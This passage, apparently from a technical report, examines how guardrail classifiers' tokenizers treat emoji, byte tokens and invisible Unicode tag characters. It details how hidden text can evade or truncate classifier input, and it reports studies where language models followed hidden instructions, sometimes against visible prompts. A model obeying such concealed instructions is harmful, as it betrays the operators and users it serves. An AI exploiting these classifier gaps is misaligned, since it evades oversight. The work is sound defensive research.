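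Aluguvelly trained ELECTRA and RoBERTa on ordinary English and then replaced common nouns and verbs in the test sentences with emoji, an average of 3.2 words per example. On SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, 93.6% of the altered examples contained at least one unknown token for ELECTRA, with a mean of 2.91. RoBERTa's tokenizer produced no unknown tokens but split the emoji into fragments, which raised its average from 1.153 tokens per word to 1.346.

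Aluguvelly then tried two remedies. One was extra training on examples with emoji and other informal changes. The other converted the emoji back into words before tokenization and needed no retraining. The table gives the accuracy on SNLI.

| Test condition | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 89.07% | 93.12% |
| Emoji, no remedy | 80.93% | 85.12% |
| Emoji, extra training | 84.67% | 92.74% |
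| Emoji converted to words | 88.71% | 92.70% |
| Both remedies | 88.96% | 92.87% |

Without a remedy, both models lost about eight percentage points, so RoBERTa's bytes were no better than ELECTRA's unknown tokens before RoBERTa had learned to use them in this task. Extra training recovered about 95% of RoBERTa's loss but only 46% of ELECTRA's. Converting emoji to words recovered about 95% for both.

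The likely reason is that RoBERTa's tokens still identified each emoji, so the model could learn what the fragments meant. ELECTRA received the same unknown token for a man, a dog and a bicycle, so training could not teach it to tell them apart. Aluguvelly gives this explanation for ELECTRA but also writes that conversion beat extra training on emoji for both models. On SNLI, however, the two remedies were about equal for RoBERTa, as expected if its tokenizer had preserved the information.

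ELECTRA probably recovered part of its loss by using the surrounding words. In one example, both sentences describe someone selling donuts to a customer, with an emoji in place of the seller. The second sentence follows from the first whoever the seller is, but ELECTRA answered "neutral" when it received an unknown token for each emoji. A model can learn that unknown tokens in matching positions usually stand for the same word. A guardrail classifier normally has no second sentence to compare, so it would have less opportunity to recover this way.

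A separate test shows that ELECTRA could learn from extra examples when its tokenizer preserved the input. Aluguvelly added slang such as "tbh" and "no cap" to the end of the second sentence. ELECTRA's vocabulary covered these expressions, but the inference training data contained none of them. Accuracy fell to 80.19%, about as low as with emoji. Extra training raised it to 89.44%, slightly above the score on the original text. Removing the slang with a filter gave only 82.36%, which is hard to explain because Aluguvelly also reports that the filter caught every added expression.

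The tokenizer explains only part of the eight-point loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received no task-specific training, lost 4.9 points on the same emoji. Some of the loss probably came from ambiguous emoji, since a single one could stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". Aluguvelly converted the emoji back to words by reversing the dictionary that had produced them. This is easier than conversion would be in practice, but it restored the exact word only 73% of the time. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied writing, both models lost less than one point with emoji.

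A program could convert the hidden "hello" back into ordinary letters without guessing, whereas conversion in Aluguvelly's study required some guessing. If the classifier's tokenizer would otherwise replace the tag characters with an unknown token, the study's results suggest that conversion would help more than additional training examples. However, the study did not test hidden text or guardrail classifiers.

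### How often models see byte tokens in training

RoBERTa's recovery suggests that a model can use byte fragments once it has seen enough examples of them. It is hard to tell whether ordinary training supplies enough, because the developers of large models rarely publish their training data. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) made an estimate for Qwen3.8, a byte-level model from Alibaba, by tokenizing 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages and weighting the results by several assumed training mixtures.

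Single-byte tokens made up about a fifth of the total, but nearly all were digits, punctuation and other ASCII characters. Fragments of split characters made up 0.15% to 0.27% of tokens in typical mixtures, and 0.66% when less common languages supplied a tenth of the text. The share depended on how well the vocabulary covered each script, and was 0.003% for Russian, 0.44% for Chinese web pages and 45% for Amharic.

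These fragments are common in absolute terms. A trillion training tokens would contain about two billion of them, and the median byte value would occur about 19 million times. But the model would have learned them mainly as parts of rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables, emoji and scripts the vocabulary doesn't cover. The tag character for "h" consists of the bytes F3, A0, 81 and A8. The last three are continuation bytes, which can occur inside characters from many scripts. Each of those three may appear millions of times in the training data without the model learning that the four bytes together stand for a letter.

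The first byte, F3, is more distinctive. It never occurred as a separate token in the 540-megabyte sample. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly associate F1, F2 and F3 with rare Chinese characters, whose UTF-8 forms begin with F0 or a lower byte. F3 begins the UTF-8 forms of code points from U+C0000 to U+FFFFF. Unicode defines only tag characters and the supplementary variation selectors (U+E0100 to U+E01EF) in that range. The rest is unassigned, reserved as noncharacters or set aside for private use. A classifier with byte tokens could therefore learn to treat F3 as a warning sign, with exceptions for valid flag emoji and variants of Chinese and Japanese characters.

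The sample could still have contained tag characters, even though F3 does not appear in the count. The count covers only single-byte tokens, so it would miss F3 if the tokenizer had joined it to the next byte in a longer token.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of training in the models' weights. A model stores a list of learned values for each token, and training usually changes the list's overall size, or norm. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, vocabulary rows that no text can select had a median norm of 0.23. F1, F2 and F3 had norms between 0.70 and 0.95, close to the median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 had norms near the untrained level, which is good evidence that the method works. Qwen3.8 has therefore probably had some training on F3, even though the public sample did not contain it as a token.

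Norms indicate only roughly how often the byte appeared, and they do not show which characters contained it. The study also covers models trained on enormous amounts of text. A guardrail classifier with a smaller training set may have had far less training on bytes, so the estimates for Qwen3.8 are a poor guide to it.

Byte tokens can also go untrained. SentencePiece's release notes, as reposted by PyUp, warn about character coverage, the share of characters in the training text that the vocabulary must cover. At 1.0, every character in that text gets its own entry, so byte fallback is not used for that text. If a model then trains on the same text, its byte tokens may never appear. The tokenizer would preserve the hidden "hello" but pass the classifier 20 tokens whose embeddings were still random. The release notes recommend setting the coverage below 1.0 so that some rare characters become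 bytes during training.

### Why a zero unknown-token rate can mislead

Engineers often check a tokenizer by measuring its unknown-token rate, the share of its output tokens that are unknown. A tokenizer with working byte fallback always scores zero, because it can represent any character as bytes. Pramod found that TinyLlama, a small language model that uses Llama 2's tokenizer, had a rate of 0.0% on all eleven scripts, even though 93.6% of its tokens for Odia were raw bytes.

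Pramod confirmed this with a calculation. Odia characters take three bytes each in UTF-8, so a tokenizer with no Odia entries should use about as many tokens for a word as the word has bytes. The average Odia word in the sample had 18.1 bytes, and TinyLlama used an average of 18.02 tokens per word. Kannada words averaged 22.60 tokens, compared with 1.34 for words in Latin script. At those rates, TinyLlama's 2,048-token window holds 1,528 words in Latin script or 91 in Kannada, but the unknown-token rate is the same for both scripts.

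Pramod measured only tokenization, not how much such fragmentation reduces accuracy. The results still show that an assessor needs to count byte tokens separately. The hidden "hello" would add 20 byte tokens to the doctored line but leave the unknown-token rate at zero.

Nawaz, Fareed and Sadaf (2026), in *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi*, compared tokenizers for Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India. To count byte tokens, they first searched for the notation that SentencePiece uses for bytes. They found none in several tokenizers where a corrected check gave rates between 1% and 30%, because byte-level tokenizers do not use that notation. The corrected check counted every token that produced a replacement character (U+FFFD) when decoded alone, as an incomplete fragment of a character does. Nawaz and colleagues did not examine which tokens triggered the check,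 so it may count some that are not bytes.

A zero unknown-token rate can also conceal deletion. Nawaz and colleagues tested fourteen existing tokenizers by encoding each sentence, decoding the tokens and counting missing characters. Two tokenizers with unknown-token rates of exactly zero had the largest losses:

- TinyLlama-Sindhi deleted every occurrence of U+06C1, a form of the Arabic letter heh that appears in common function words. This affected 24.9% of sentences in one test set. It also deleted emoji, Chinese and Cyrillic characters, and mathematical symbols.
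- FahadQazi BPE deleted individual Latin letters, including "A", "p", "f" and "v" from an ordinary English sentence. It lost characters in 16.15% of sentences from the Sindhi Wikipedia, where Latin letters are common in citations.

TinyLlama-Sindhi extends the TinyLlama tokenizer in Pramod's study with 10,681 Sindhi entries. The original turned unfamiliar characters into bytes, but the extended version deleted them. Nawaz and colleagues do not explain the change. A tokenizer could lose its byte fallback during conversion if its developer did not turn on that option in Hugging Face's library. Knowing a tokenizer's family is therefore not enough to predict how a particular copy treats unknown characters.

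FahadQazi BPE may have a different fault. About 7% of its tokens decoded to a replacement character, which suggests a byte-level method. Such a method preserves all text only if the vocabulary contains all 256 byte values. A tokenizer built from Sindhi text might lack the bytes for some Latin letters, and without an unknown token, it would have to fail or drop those letters. Hugging Face's documentation lists the unknown token as optional for byte-pair encoding, so a developer could create such a tokenizer without seeing an error message.

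Results for three of the tokenizers in the comparison show why one measurement is not enough. The first two numeric columns are averages over four test sets, and the last is the largest loss on any one set.

| Tokenizer | Treatment of many unfamiliar characters | Unknown tokens | Byte tokens | Characters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SindhiLM v1 | Replaces them with unknown tokens | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.08% |
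| Llama 3.2 | Splits them into bytes | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| TinyLlama-Sindhi | Deletes them | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.41% |

SindhiLM v1 has only 43 vocabulary entries and replaces a lot of text with unknown tokens, yet its measured loss is small. The test counts a loss only when the decoded sentence is shorter than the original. If the decoder writes a placeholder for each unknown token, the decoded sentence can be as long as the original or longer, even though characters are missing.

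Nawaz and colleagues' own tokenizer lost no characters in this test. It combines byte fallback with a character coverage of 1.0, which SentencePiece's release notes warn about, so a model trained on the same text as the tokenizer might never encounter the byte tokens. They did not train a model with it, so they could not measure the effect.

Their loss figures are also of little use for judging how tokenizers handle invisible characters. Nawaz and colleagues applied NFKC to both the original and decoded sentences and removed zero-width characters before comparing them. They did this so that routine cleaning would not count as an error, but it also means that a tokenizer could delete every joiner in a text and still have a loss of zero.

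## How speed and memory limits shape a classifier's tokenizer

A tokenizer with an entry for every Unicode character would not need an unknown token. Developers rarely build one, because each entry takes up memory and needs training examples. Byte tokens can represent any text with a small vocabulary, but they make inputs longer and slower to process. When a guardrail classifier has to answer within a fraction of a second, losing a few rare characters can seem acceptable.

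### What a vocabulary costs

The values a model learns for a token form its embedding. With V vocabulary entries and d values for each, the table of embeddings has

V × d parameters.

DeBERTa is a family of compact BERT-style models that developers often fine-tune as classifiers. According to Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3*, the base version has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries with 768 values each. The lookup table that stores these values therefore has about 98 million parameters, more than half of the model's total. The rest of the network, the backbone, has 86 million.

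The multilingual version has the same backbone but 250,000 entries, so its table has about 192 million parameters, which Microsoft rounds to 190 million. In the extra-small version, each entry has only 384 values, but the table is still more than twice the size of the backbone. The totals in *DebertaV3Backbone model*, a documentation page for Keras, a separate software library, match these calculations.

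| Version | Entries | Values per entry | Embedding table | Backbone | Total in Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 128,000 | 768 | 98 million | 86 million | 183.8 million |
| Multilingual base | 250,000 | 768 | 192 million | 86 million | 278.2 million |
| Extra small | 128,000 | 384 | 49 million | 22 million | 70.7 million |

Meta built the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 on the multilingual version and the smaller one on the extra-small version. The "86M" and "22M" in their names are the parameter counts of the backbones alone. If Meta kept the original vocabularies, the full models have about 278 million and 71 million parameters, which take up 1.1 and 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

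A large embedding table takes up memory but adds very little time, because the software goes straight to each token's row however many rows there are. A generative model also has to score every vocabulary entry each time it writes a token, but a classifier only scores its labels. A larger vocabulary can make a classifier faster, because common words split into fewer tokens.

Unicode has nearly 160,000 assigned characters. Giving each one an entry with 768 values would take about 123 million parameters, more than the whole backbone of the larger Prompt Guard, and most would rarely be used. But the 96 tag characters from U+E0020 to U+E007F would need only 73,728 parameters, less than 0.04% of the multilingual table. Adding all 256 variation selectors in the two main ranges would bring this to 0.14%. Memory limits are a good reason to leave out rare characters in general, but they can't explain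 the absence of these few, which are usually missing because tokenizer software chooses entries by frequency.

### How character coverage excludes rare characters

SentencePiece controls this choice with a setting called `character_coverage`, which defaults to 0.9995 according to *The training options for the spm_train*. At that setting, the software counts the characters in the tokenizer's training text and keeps the most frequent ones until they account for 99.95% of all occurrences. In a text of one million characters, it can leave out any number of rare characters, as long as they occur no more than 500 times in total. Those characters become unknown tokens, or bytes if the developer has turned on byte fallback.

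This is usually sensible, because a common word fragment in the same slot would get many more training examples and also shorten ordinary text.

The best character coverage setting depends on the writing system. SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, recommends 0.9995 for languages with large character sets, such as Japanese, and 1.0 for those with small ones. i6-core's developers, who work on another speech toolkit, note that the default of 0.9995 dropped their least-used character. This can happen because a single letter in an alphabet of a few dozen can make up less than 0.05% of the text.

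NVIDIA publishes a typical configuration for a general-purpose tokenizer, with 32,000 vocabulary entries, a character coverage of 0.9995 and byte fallback. At this coverage, the byte tokens get some training.

Even a coverage of 1.0 includes only characters that occur in the tokenizer's training text. If that text has no tag characters, which the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain, the vocabulary won't have them either. SentencePiece has a `required_chars` option that forces chosen characters into a new vocabulary, but a guardrail developer who starts from a pretrained model normally inherits its vocabulary. The developer can add embedding rows for tag characters later, but they start out untrained, and they have no effect if the normaliser deletes the characters first.

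### What Llama Prompt Guard 2 gains and gives up

Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* compares both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 with the first version. Meta timed each classifier on a full 512-token input, using an Nvidia A100 chip. For the accuracy test, it used English prompts from a private benchmark and set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of attacks prevented in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, when the agents lost 3% of their usefulness.

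| Classifier | Time per input | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 92.4 ms | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 92.4 ms | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 19.3 ms | 88.7% | 78.4% |

The smaller model answers in about a fifth of the time the larger one takes, but on the private benchmark it misses more than four times as many attacks (113 in 1,000, compared with 25). Meta describes the smaller model's loss of performance as minimal, which matches the small gap in AgentDojo.

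The first version has the same backbone size and speed as the larger model in the second version, yet it caught far fewer attacks. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts. Better training can therefore greatly improve a classifier without slowing it down, provided the tokens contain what it needs to learn.

Meta's 92.4 milliseconds is about ten times the latency reported in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, which used a newer chip and probably shorter inputs. With a full window on an A100, the larger model would meet the 100-millisecond target in *Persona Guardrail* but miss the 50-millisecond limit in *COGNIT-Guard*, while the smaller model would meet both.

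The choice of model size also affects the tokenizer, because the two base models have different vocabularies. Meta found no multilingual version of the smaller base model to start from. A character with its own entry in the larger model's 250,000-entry vocabulary may be missing from the smaller model's vocabulary. An operator who tests hidden text on the larger classifier and then deploys the smaller one to save time can't assume the result still holds.

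Meta modified the tokenizer for both sizes of its classifier to resist two kinds of manipulation, inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. If someone puts spaces between the letters of "hello", a standard tokenizer may produce five single-letter tokens instead of one. A classifier trained on ordinary text has seen few such sequences. Meta doesn't explain on the model card how the new tokenizer handles them.

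Meta also doesn't claim any protection against invisible characters. The model card has no information about tag characters, joiners or variation selectors, or about whether the tokenizer deletes unfamiliar characters, replaces them or splits them into bytes. A defence against inserted spaces may not cover these invisible characters, because Unicode doesn't class them as whitespace. If the modified tokenizer did remove them to rejoin a broken word, it could also delete a hidden message.

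The high recall on Meta's benchmark does not show whether the tokenizer keeps hidden text, since Meta does not report that the benchmark contains any. The classifier's label for the doctored line would not show this either. Meta defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. A hidden "hello" does not do that, so "benign" is the correct label whether or not the tokenizer kept the word.

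### How hidden text can fill the window

If a tokenizer keeps tag characters as bytes, each one takes four tokens. A 512-token window then holds

512 ÷ 4 = 128 hidden characters,

or about 20 English words. BERT-style classifiers usually reserve two tokens for special markers, which leaves room for 127 characters and half of the next.

Hidden characters can fill a classifier's input limit while remaining invisible to readers. If the software then truncates the input from the end, the classifier never receives the text after them, even when the whole message looks short. A character limit may not catch this, because the doctored line would have only 147 code points with 128 hidden letters instead of five. To find out whether a message fits, an operator has to count tokens with the classifier's own tokenizer.

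Rejecting every message that is too long would also block legitimate users. A 512-token window holds only 22 words of Kannada at the rate Pramod measured with TinyLlama's tokenizer.

Hidden text adds little to the length of the input when a tokenizer deletes it or merges it into one unknown token. Byte fallback preserves hidden characters but splits each one into several tokens, so a developer who switches to it also has to check how the system handles long inputs.

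### What segment scanning recovers and what it can split

Meta recommends splitting a long message into segments and scanning each one. A message of 2,040 tokens makes four segments of 510, each with room for two markers. If the hardware can run the four scans in parallel, they take about as long as one scan but use four times the computing power. The classifier also receives the text that truncation would have removed.

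Scanning can't recover characters that the normaliser deleted or letters that became unknown tokens, because the same tokenizer processes every segment.

More segments also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of one, a message with four segments would have a chance of

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%,

and one with 20 segments about 18%. Segments of the same message tend to resemble each other, so the real increase is probably smaller. An operator should still choose the alarm threshold by testing whole messages.

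A boundary between segments can separate parts that only make sense together, so each half of a split instruction may look harmless. If the software splits the list of tokens, the boundary can fall inside a character. With 510 tokens per segment and four per tag character, a long hidden text would break after two of the 128th character's four bytes, and neither half identifies the letter.

Overlapping segments reduce this risk. If each segment repeats the last 100 tokens of the one before, any passage of up to 100 tokens appears whole in at least one segment. The 2,040-token message then needs five segments instead of four. An overlap chosen for ordinary text may still be too short for hidden text. One hundred tokens can hold a long English sentence but, at four tokens per character, only 25 hidden letters, or about four words.

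Splitting the raw text by characters avoids separating the bytes of a single character, but it can reintroduce truncation. A segment of 512 ordinary English characters fits easily in a 512-token window, but 512 tag characters could produce 2,048 tokens, and the classifier would receive only the first quarter. The software therefore still has to check the token count of every segment.

### TokSuite's comparison of fourteen tokenizers

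The choice of tokenizer is hard to study because published models also differ in their training data, size and design. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had about a billion parameters outside the embeddings and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

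The team then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and on versions that native speakers had altered with typing errors, lookalike characters, zero-width characters and other changes. The team measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 72% is a drop of 0.20. A negative drop means accuracy improved.

The table shows four of the tokenizers. ByT5 works directly on bytes, mBERT is the multilingual WordPiece tokenizer that Pramod also tested, XGLM applies NFKC, and TokenMonster is an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 entries. The styled letters include full-width, script and circled ones.

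| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Overall drop | Zero-width, Farsi | Zero-width, Chinese | Styled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 5.79 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| mBERT | 1.54 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| XGLM | 1.56 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| TokenMonster | 4.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Average of all fourteen | 2.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

ByT5's overall score is only slightly better than average, and three subword tokenizers match it, although Altıntaş and colleagues describe it as substantially more robust than standard subword tokenizers. ByT5 did best on spelling and grammar mistakes. With these mistakes in English text, its performance fell by 0.04, compared with an average of 0.11, probably because a typing error changes only a few bytes but can make a subword tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

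The results for zero-width characters show why a designer might delete them. In Farsi, mBERT, whose tokenizer normalises or removes these characters, had the smallest drop of all fourteen. ByT5 kept them and lost more than three times as much. Its improvement in Chinese may be chance, since the benchmark has only 40 basic questions per language and a change of 0.11 is about four answers.

The zero-width characters in these questions were noise, and the visible text contained everything the model needed, so a good robustness score does not show that a tokenizer preserves hidden text. TokenMonster had the best overall score, yet Altıntaş and colleagues list it as ignoring unknown characters (although elsewhere they say it splits an emoji into bytes).

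Larger models did not solve the problem. The team trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and the models' overall drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22.

ByT5's main disadvantage is the length of its inputs. It used 3.8 times as many tokens per word as mBERT, so a 512-token window would hold about 88 words instead of 332. The same number of training tokens covered 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's model and 446 for mBERT's. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text to check whether this explained the differences in robustness, and found the same pattern.

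### Would a byte-level classifier solve the problem?

A byte-level classifier would need very little memory for its vocabulary. ByT5's vocabulary has 259 entries, which would take about 0.2 million parameters at 768 values each, compared with 192 million for multilingual DeBERTa's. Without a normaliser, a byte-level classifier would also preserve every invisible character, so the clean and doctored lines would have different tokens.

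Using bytes saves memory but slows the classifier. If processing time grew only in proportion to the number of tokens, an input that now takes the larger Prompt Guard 92.4 milliseconds would take about 350 milliseconds as bytes. The actual time could be longer, because a standard network of this type compares every token with every other, and an input 3.8 times as long requires about 14 times as many comparisons. A developer could compensate with a smaller or more efficient network, but it might be less accurate.

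*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train byte-level models more efficiently. During training, 90% of the samples are compressed and 10% are raw bytes, with markers to distinguish them. Either an ordinary tokenizer or a small neural network compresses the samples. After training, the model works on raw bytes alone.

The team trained models to write code and measured how often their first attempt passed a set of tests. The first two columns below show results for the smallest and largest models on HumanEval-Plus, a set of programming problems. The last two show results for models with seven billion parameters on another version of these problems. For the "altered" column, a model had to solve all five variants of a problem, with changes such as different spacing or variable names.

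| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters | 7 billion, original | 7 billion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | 17.7% | 29.3% | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes only | 15.9% | 24.4% | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Bytes and tokenizer output | 12.2% | 30.5% | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| Bytes and neural compression | 13.4% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 19.8% |

The model trained only on bytes did better than the tokenizer-based model on the altered problems but worse on the originals. The mixed methods kept this advantage and recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. The gap was largest for changes in formatting, such as whitespace and indentation.

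These results are less encouraging for a guardrail classifier. At 0.5 billion parameters, both mixed methods did worse than training on bytes alone, and the backbone of the larger Prompt Guard model is only about a sixth of that size. The method makes training more efficient, but the tightest limit on a guardrail is usually response time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models still have to process long byte sequences in use. They worked mainly with code and did not test hidden characters or classifiers.

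Even a fast byte-level classifier would have to learn what the bytes mean. ByT5 received every byte of TokSuite's styled letters, but its accuracy still fell by more than half because it had not learned to identify the letters from those bytes. XGLM's tokenizer converted them to ordinary letters first, and its drop was only 0.09.

Tag characters are probably rarer than styled letters in ordinary training text, so a byte-level classifier is unlikely to learn to read them unless its developer adds examples. RoBERTa's recovery in Aluguvelly's emoji study suggests that such training could work. But the developer would need examples of each way of hiding text. Training on tag characters would help little with messages hidden in variation selectors, which have different bytes and no built-in correspondence to letters.

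## When the protected model can read text that the classifier misses

A classifier's failure to read hidden text does harm only if the protected model reads the text and acts on it. Here, a model can read text if the letters reach it as distinct tokens and it can work out what they spell. The classifier and the protected model may each be able or unable to read the text, which gives four combinations.

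| | Protected model cannot read the hidden text | Protected model can read the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier cannot read it** | No immediate effect, but no warning either | Dangerous mismatch: the model may follow an instruction that nothing has checked |
| **Classifier can read it** | Possible false alarm, or a useful warning of an attempted attack | Ordinary screening, which can still fail |

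Testing the classifier alone covers only the rows of this table. An operator also has to know how the protected model handles the same characters, and this can change when the operator upgrades that model.

Microsoft (2026) found a similar mismatch in email, where the readers were people rather than a protected model. In a large phishing campaign, the sender inserted invisible tag characters into financial words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words, but recipients still saw them whole. A filter that deleted the tag characters first would have recovered the words.

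### How often models followed hidden instructions

*Reverse CAPTCHA* tested whether language models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each of its 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer, so the reply showed whether the model had followed it. The evaluation covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two families of invisible characters, zero-width characters and tag characters.

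Some versions included hints in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The hints ranged from a statement that hidden text was present to a full explanation of how to decode it. Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python code, and the models produced 8,308 outputs in total. A reply counted as compliance only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the visible one.

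The table's first two result columns average over both character families and all hint levels. The last two average over all hint levels, with and without the tool.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
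| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The averages combine very different conditions. With neither the tool nor hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. The highest rates, 98% to 100%, occurred only with both the tool and hints.

The tool helps because a model can write a short program to decode the characters exactly, instead of working them out as it writes its answer. Most of the compliant replies with the tool contained such a program. The model presumably had to copy the hidden characters into its code, which would mean its tokenizer preserved them.

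The two providers' models also differed. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 complied in about 70% of cases with zero-width characters but almost never with tag characters. Claude Opus 4 reached 100% with tag characters and 48% to 68% with zero-width characters. But Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, complied slightly more often with zero-width characters.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may merge tag characters, but does not test this. The explanation is doubtful because Firestone and colleagues found that OpenAI's tokenizers use byte-level BPE, which preserves the letters. A filter in front of the model or a difference in training could produce the same result.

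### What the compliance rates mean for a guardrail

*Reverse CAPTCHA* tested the models without a guardrail classifier in front of them. To estimate how often an attack would succeed, an operator must multiply the share of hidden instructions the classifier misses by the share of those that the protected model follows. If the classifier missed every one and the model followed 1.1%, then 1.1% would succeed. If the classifier missed only a fifth but the model followed 71.2%, about 14% would succeed. The first combination would be safer despite its weaker classifier, because its model rarely follows the hidden instructions.

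The high rates apply only to attackers who can supply hints. Someone who controls only a web page or document normally can't add hints to the system prompt, so the results without hints are the better guide to that threat. An attacker who can also change the descriptions of an agent's tools might be able to supply them. For everyone else, the results with hints show what a model can decode, rather than what it would do without hints.

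The hidden instructions were also harmless, and models may treat an obvious attack differently. In one version of the test, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions, Claude Opus 4's compliance rate fell from 32.0% for the plain request to 23.9%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 11.8% to 6.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests that the forceful wording may have made the model more inclined to obey.

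However, this comparison is uneven because the attack wording always came with full hints, while the figures for the plain request also include cases with partial hints or none. The extra hints could explain why Sonnet complied more often. They also make it more impressive that Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often, since both had more help with decoding.

The grading was automatic and missed some valid answers. On questions with no hidden text, accuracy was between 62% and 90%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool. *Reverse CAPTCHA* attributes the drop to longer replies that the grader scored incorrectly, not to worse knowledge of trivia. The evaluation also covered only single exchanges and included no models with downloadable weights.

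### Tests of newer models

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested a wider range of models to help teachers tell when a student had pasted an assignment into a chatbot and submitted the reply. Each assignment contained an instruction, hidden in tag characters, to add a reminder about academic integrity and a fixed marker to the reply. Each model received each of four assignments three times, with no hints.

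Six of the 13 model configurations never produced the marker. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the main comparison produced it in every trial, as did Alibaba's large Qwen3-235B model. By contrast, *Reverse CAPTCHA* found rates of at most 1.1% without hints or tools.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. A model could follow both the visible and hidden instructions by completing the assignment and adding the marker. A trivia question had only one correct answer, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* did not count replies that gave both the visible and hidden answers. The studies also used different models and ways of accessing them, and Aiersilan and colleagues combined their own trials with published reports. Even so, an operator should not assume that hidden text without hints is harmless.

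Qwen2.5-72B, an earlier Alibaba model, received the hidden text but never acted on it, according to Aiersilan and colleagues. If an operator replaced it with Qwen3-235B, a gap in the classifier that had been harmless could become dangerous without any change to the classifier.

For the other five configurations whose replies lacked the marker, the team concluded that the hidden characters never reached the model. They attribute this to an input filter in the GPT-5 series and to the tokenizer in Llama 3, Llama 4 and Mistral's Large and Medium models. The tokenizer explanation is also doubtful here, because Llama 3's byte-level BPE and Mistral's byte fallback should keep the characters unless an earlier step removes them. These models may have received the bytes but been unable to interpret them, or a hosting service may have removed the characters. Either could explain a reply without the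 marker.

On 5 August 2026, the team tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash through their programming interfaces. All three produced the marker in all six trials. The researchers then added visible instructions to the prompt to see whether these would prevent it:

- When the prompt told the model to ignore instructions in the assignment, or to treat the assignment as data, each model produced the marker in at most one trial per wording.
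- When the prompt only prohibited extra lines and reminders, Gemini 3.6 Flash never produced the marker. The other two produced it in 11 of 12 trials, against the visible instruction.

A standing instruction about which text to obey could therefore reduce the risk from hidden text. But the hidden instruction in this test was harmless and contained nothing meant to overcome such a defence, so the results may not apply to a determined attacker.

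Two other recent models did not follow the hidden instructions when the team tested them through their chat products. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies gave no sign of the hidden text. Claude Opus 5 could read the text, which a classifier might have missed, but it told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and said that it had not followed them.

Claude Opus 5's summary also shows that no filter had removed the characters before they reached the model. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* had reported that input cleaning protected Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. Filters can change between versions, and a company may filter its chat product but not its API. An operator therefore has to test the version and interface that its application uses.

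### Why classifiers miss hidden text

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* and found that text hidden in Unicode was among the input types the detectors missed most often. Detection rates cannot show why the detectors missed it. The tokenizer may have lost the hidden text, truncation may have cut it off, or the classifier may have received it but lacked the training to recognise it.

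Hackett and colleagues focus mainly on training. They argue that the detectors had learned from different data and that a guardrail's training data may also differ from the protected model's. They add that a guardrail may accept shorter inputs or support fewer tokens. They did not compare the detectors' token sequences, so their results do not show how many misses the tokenizer caused.

Two of the six detectors are versions of the same product, built on the same base model. The newer version missed far fewer altered inputs overall, probably mostly because of better training, since developers normally keep the base model's tokenizer. Hidden text remained its main weakness, either because the tokenizer lost the text or because the new training data contained no examples of it, and this result fits both explanations.

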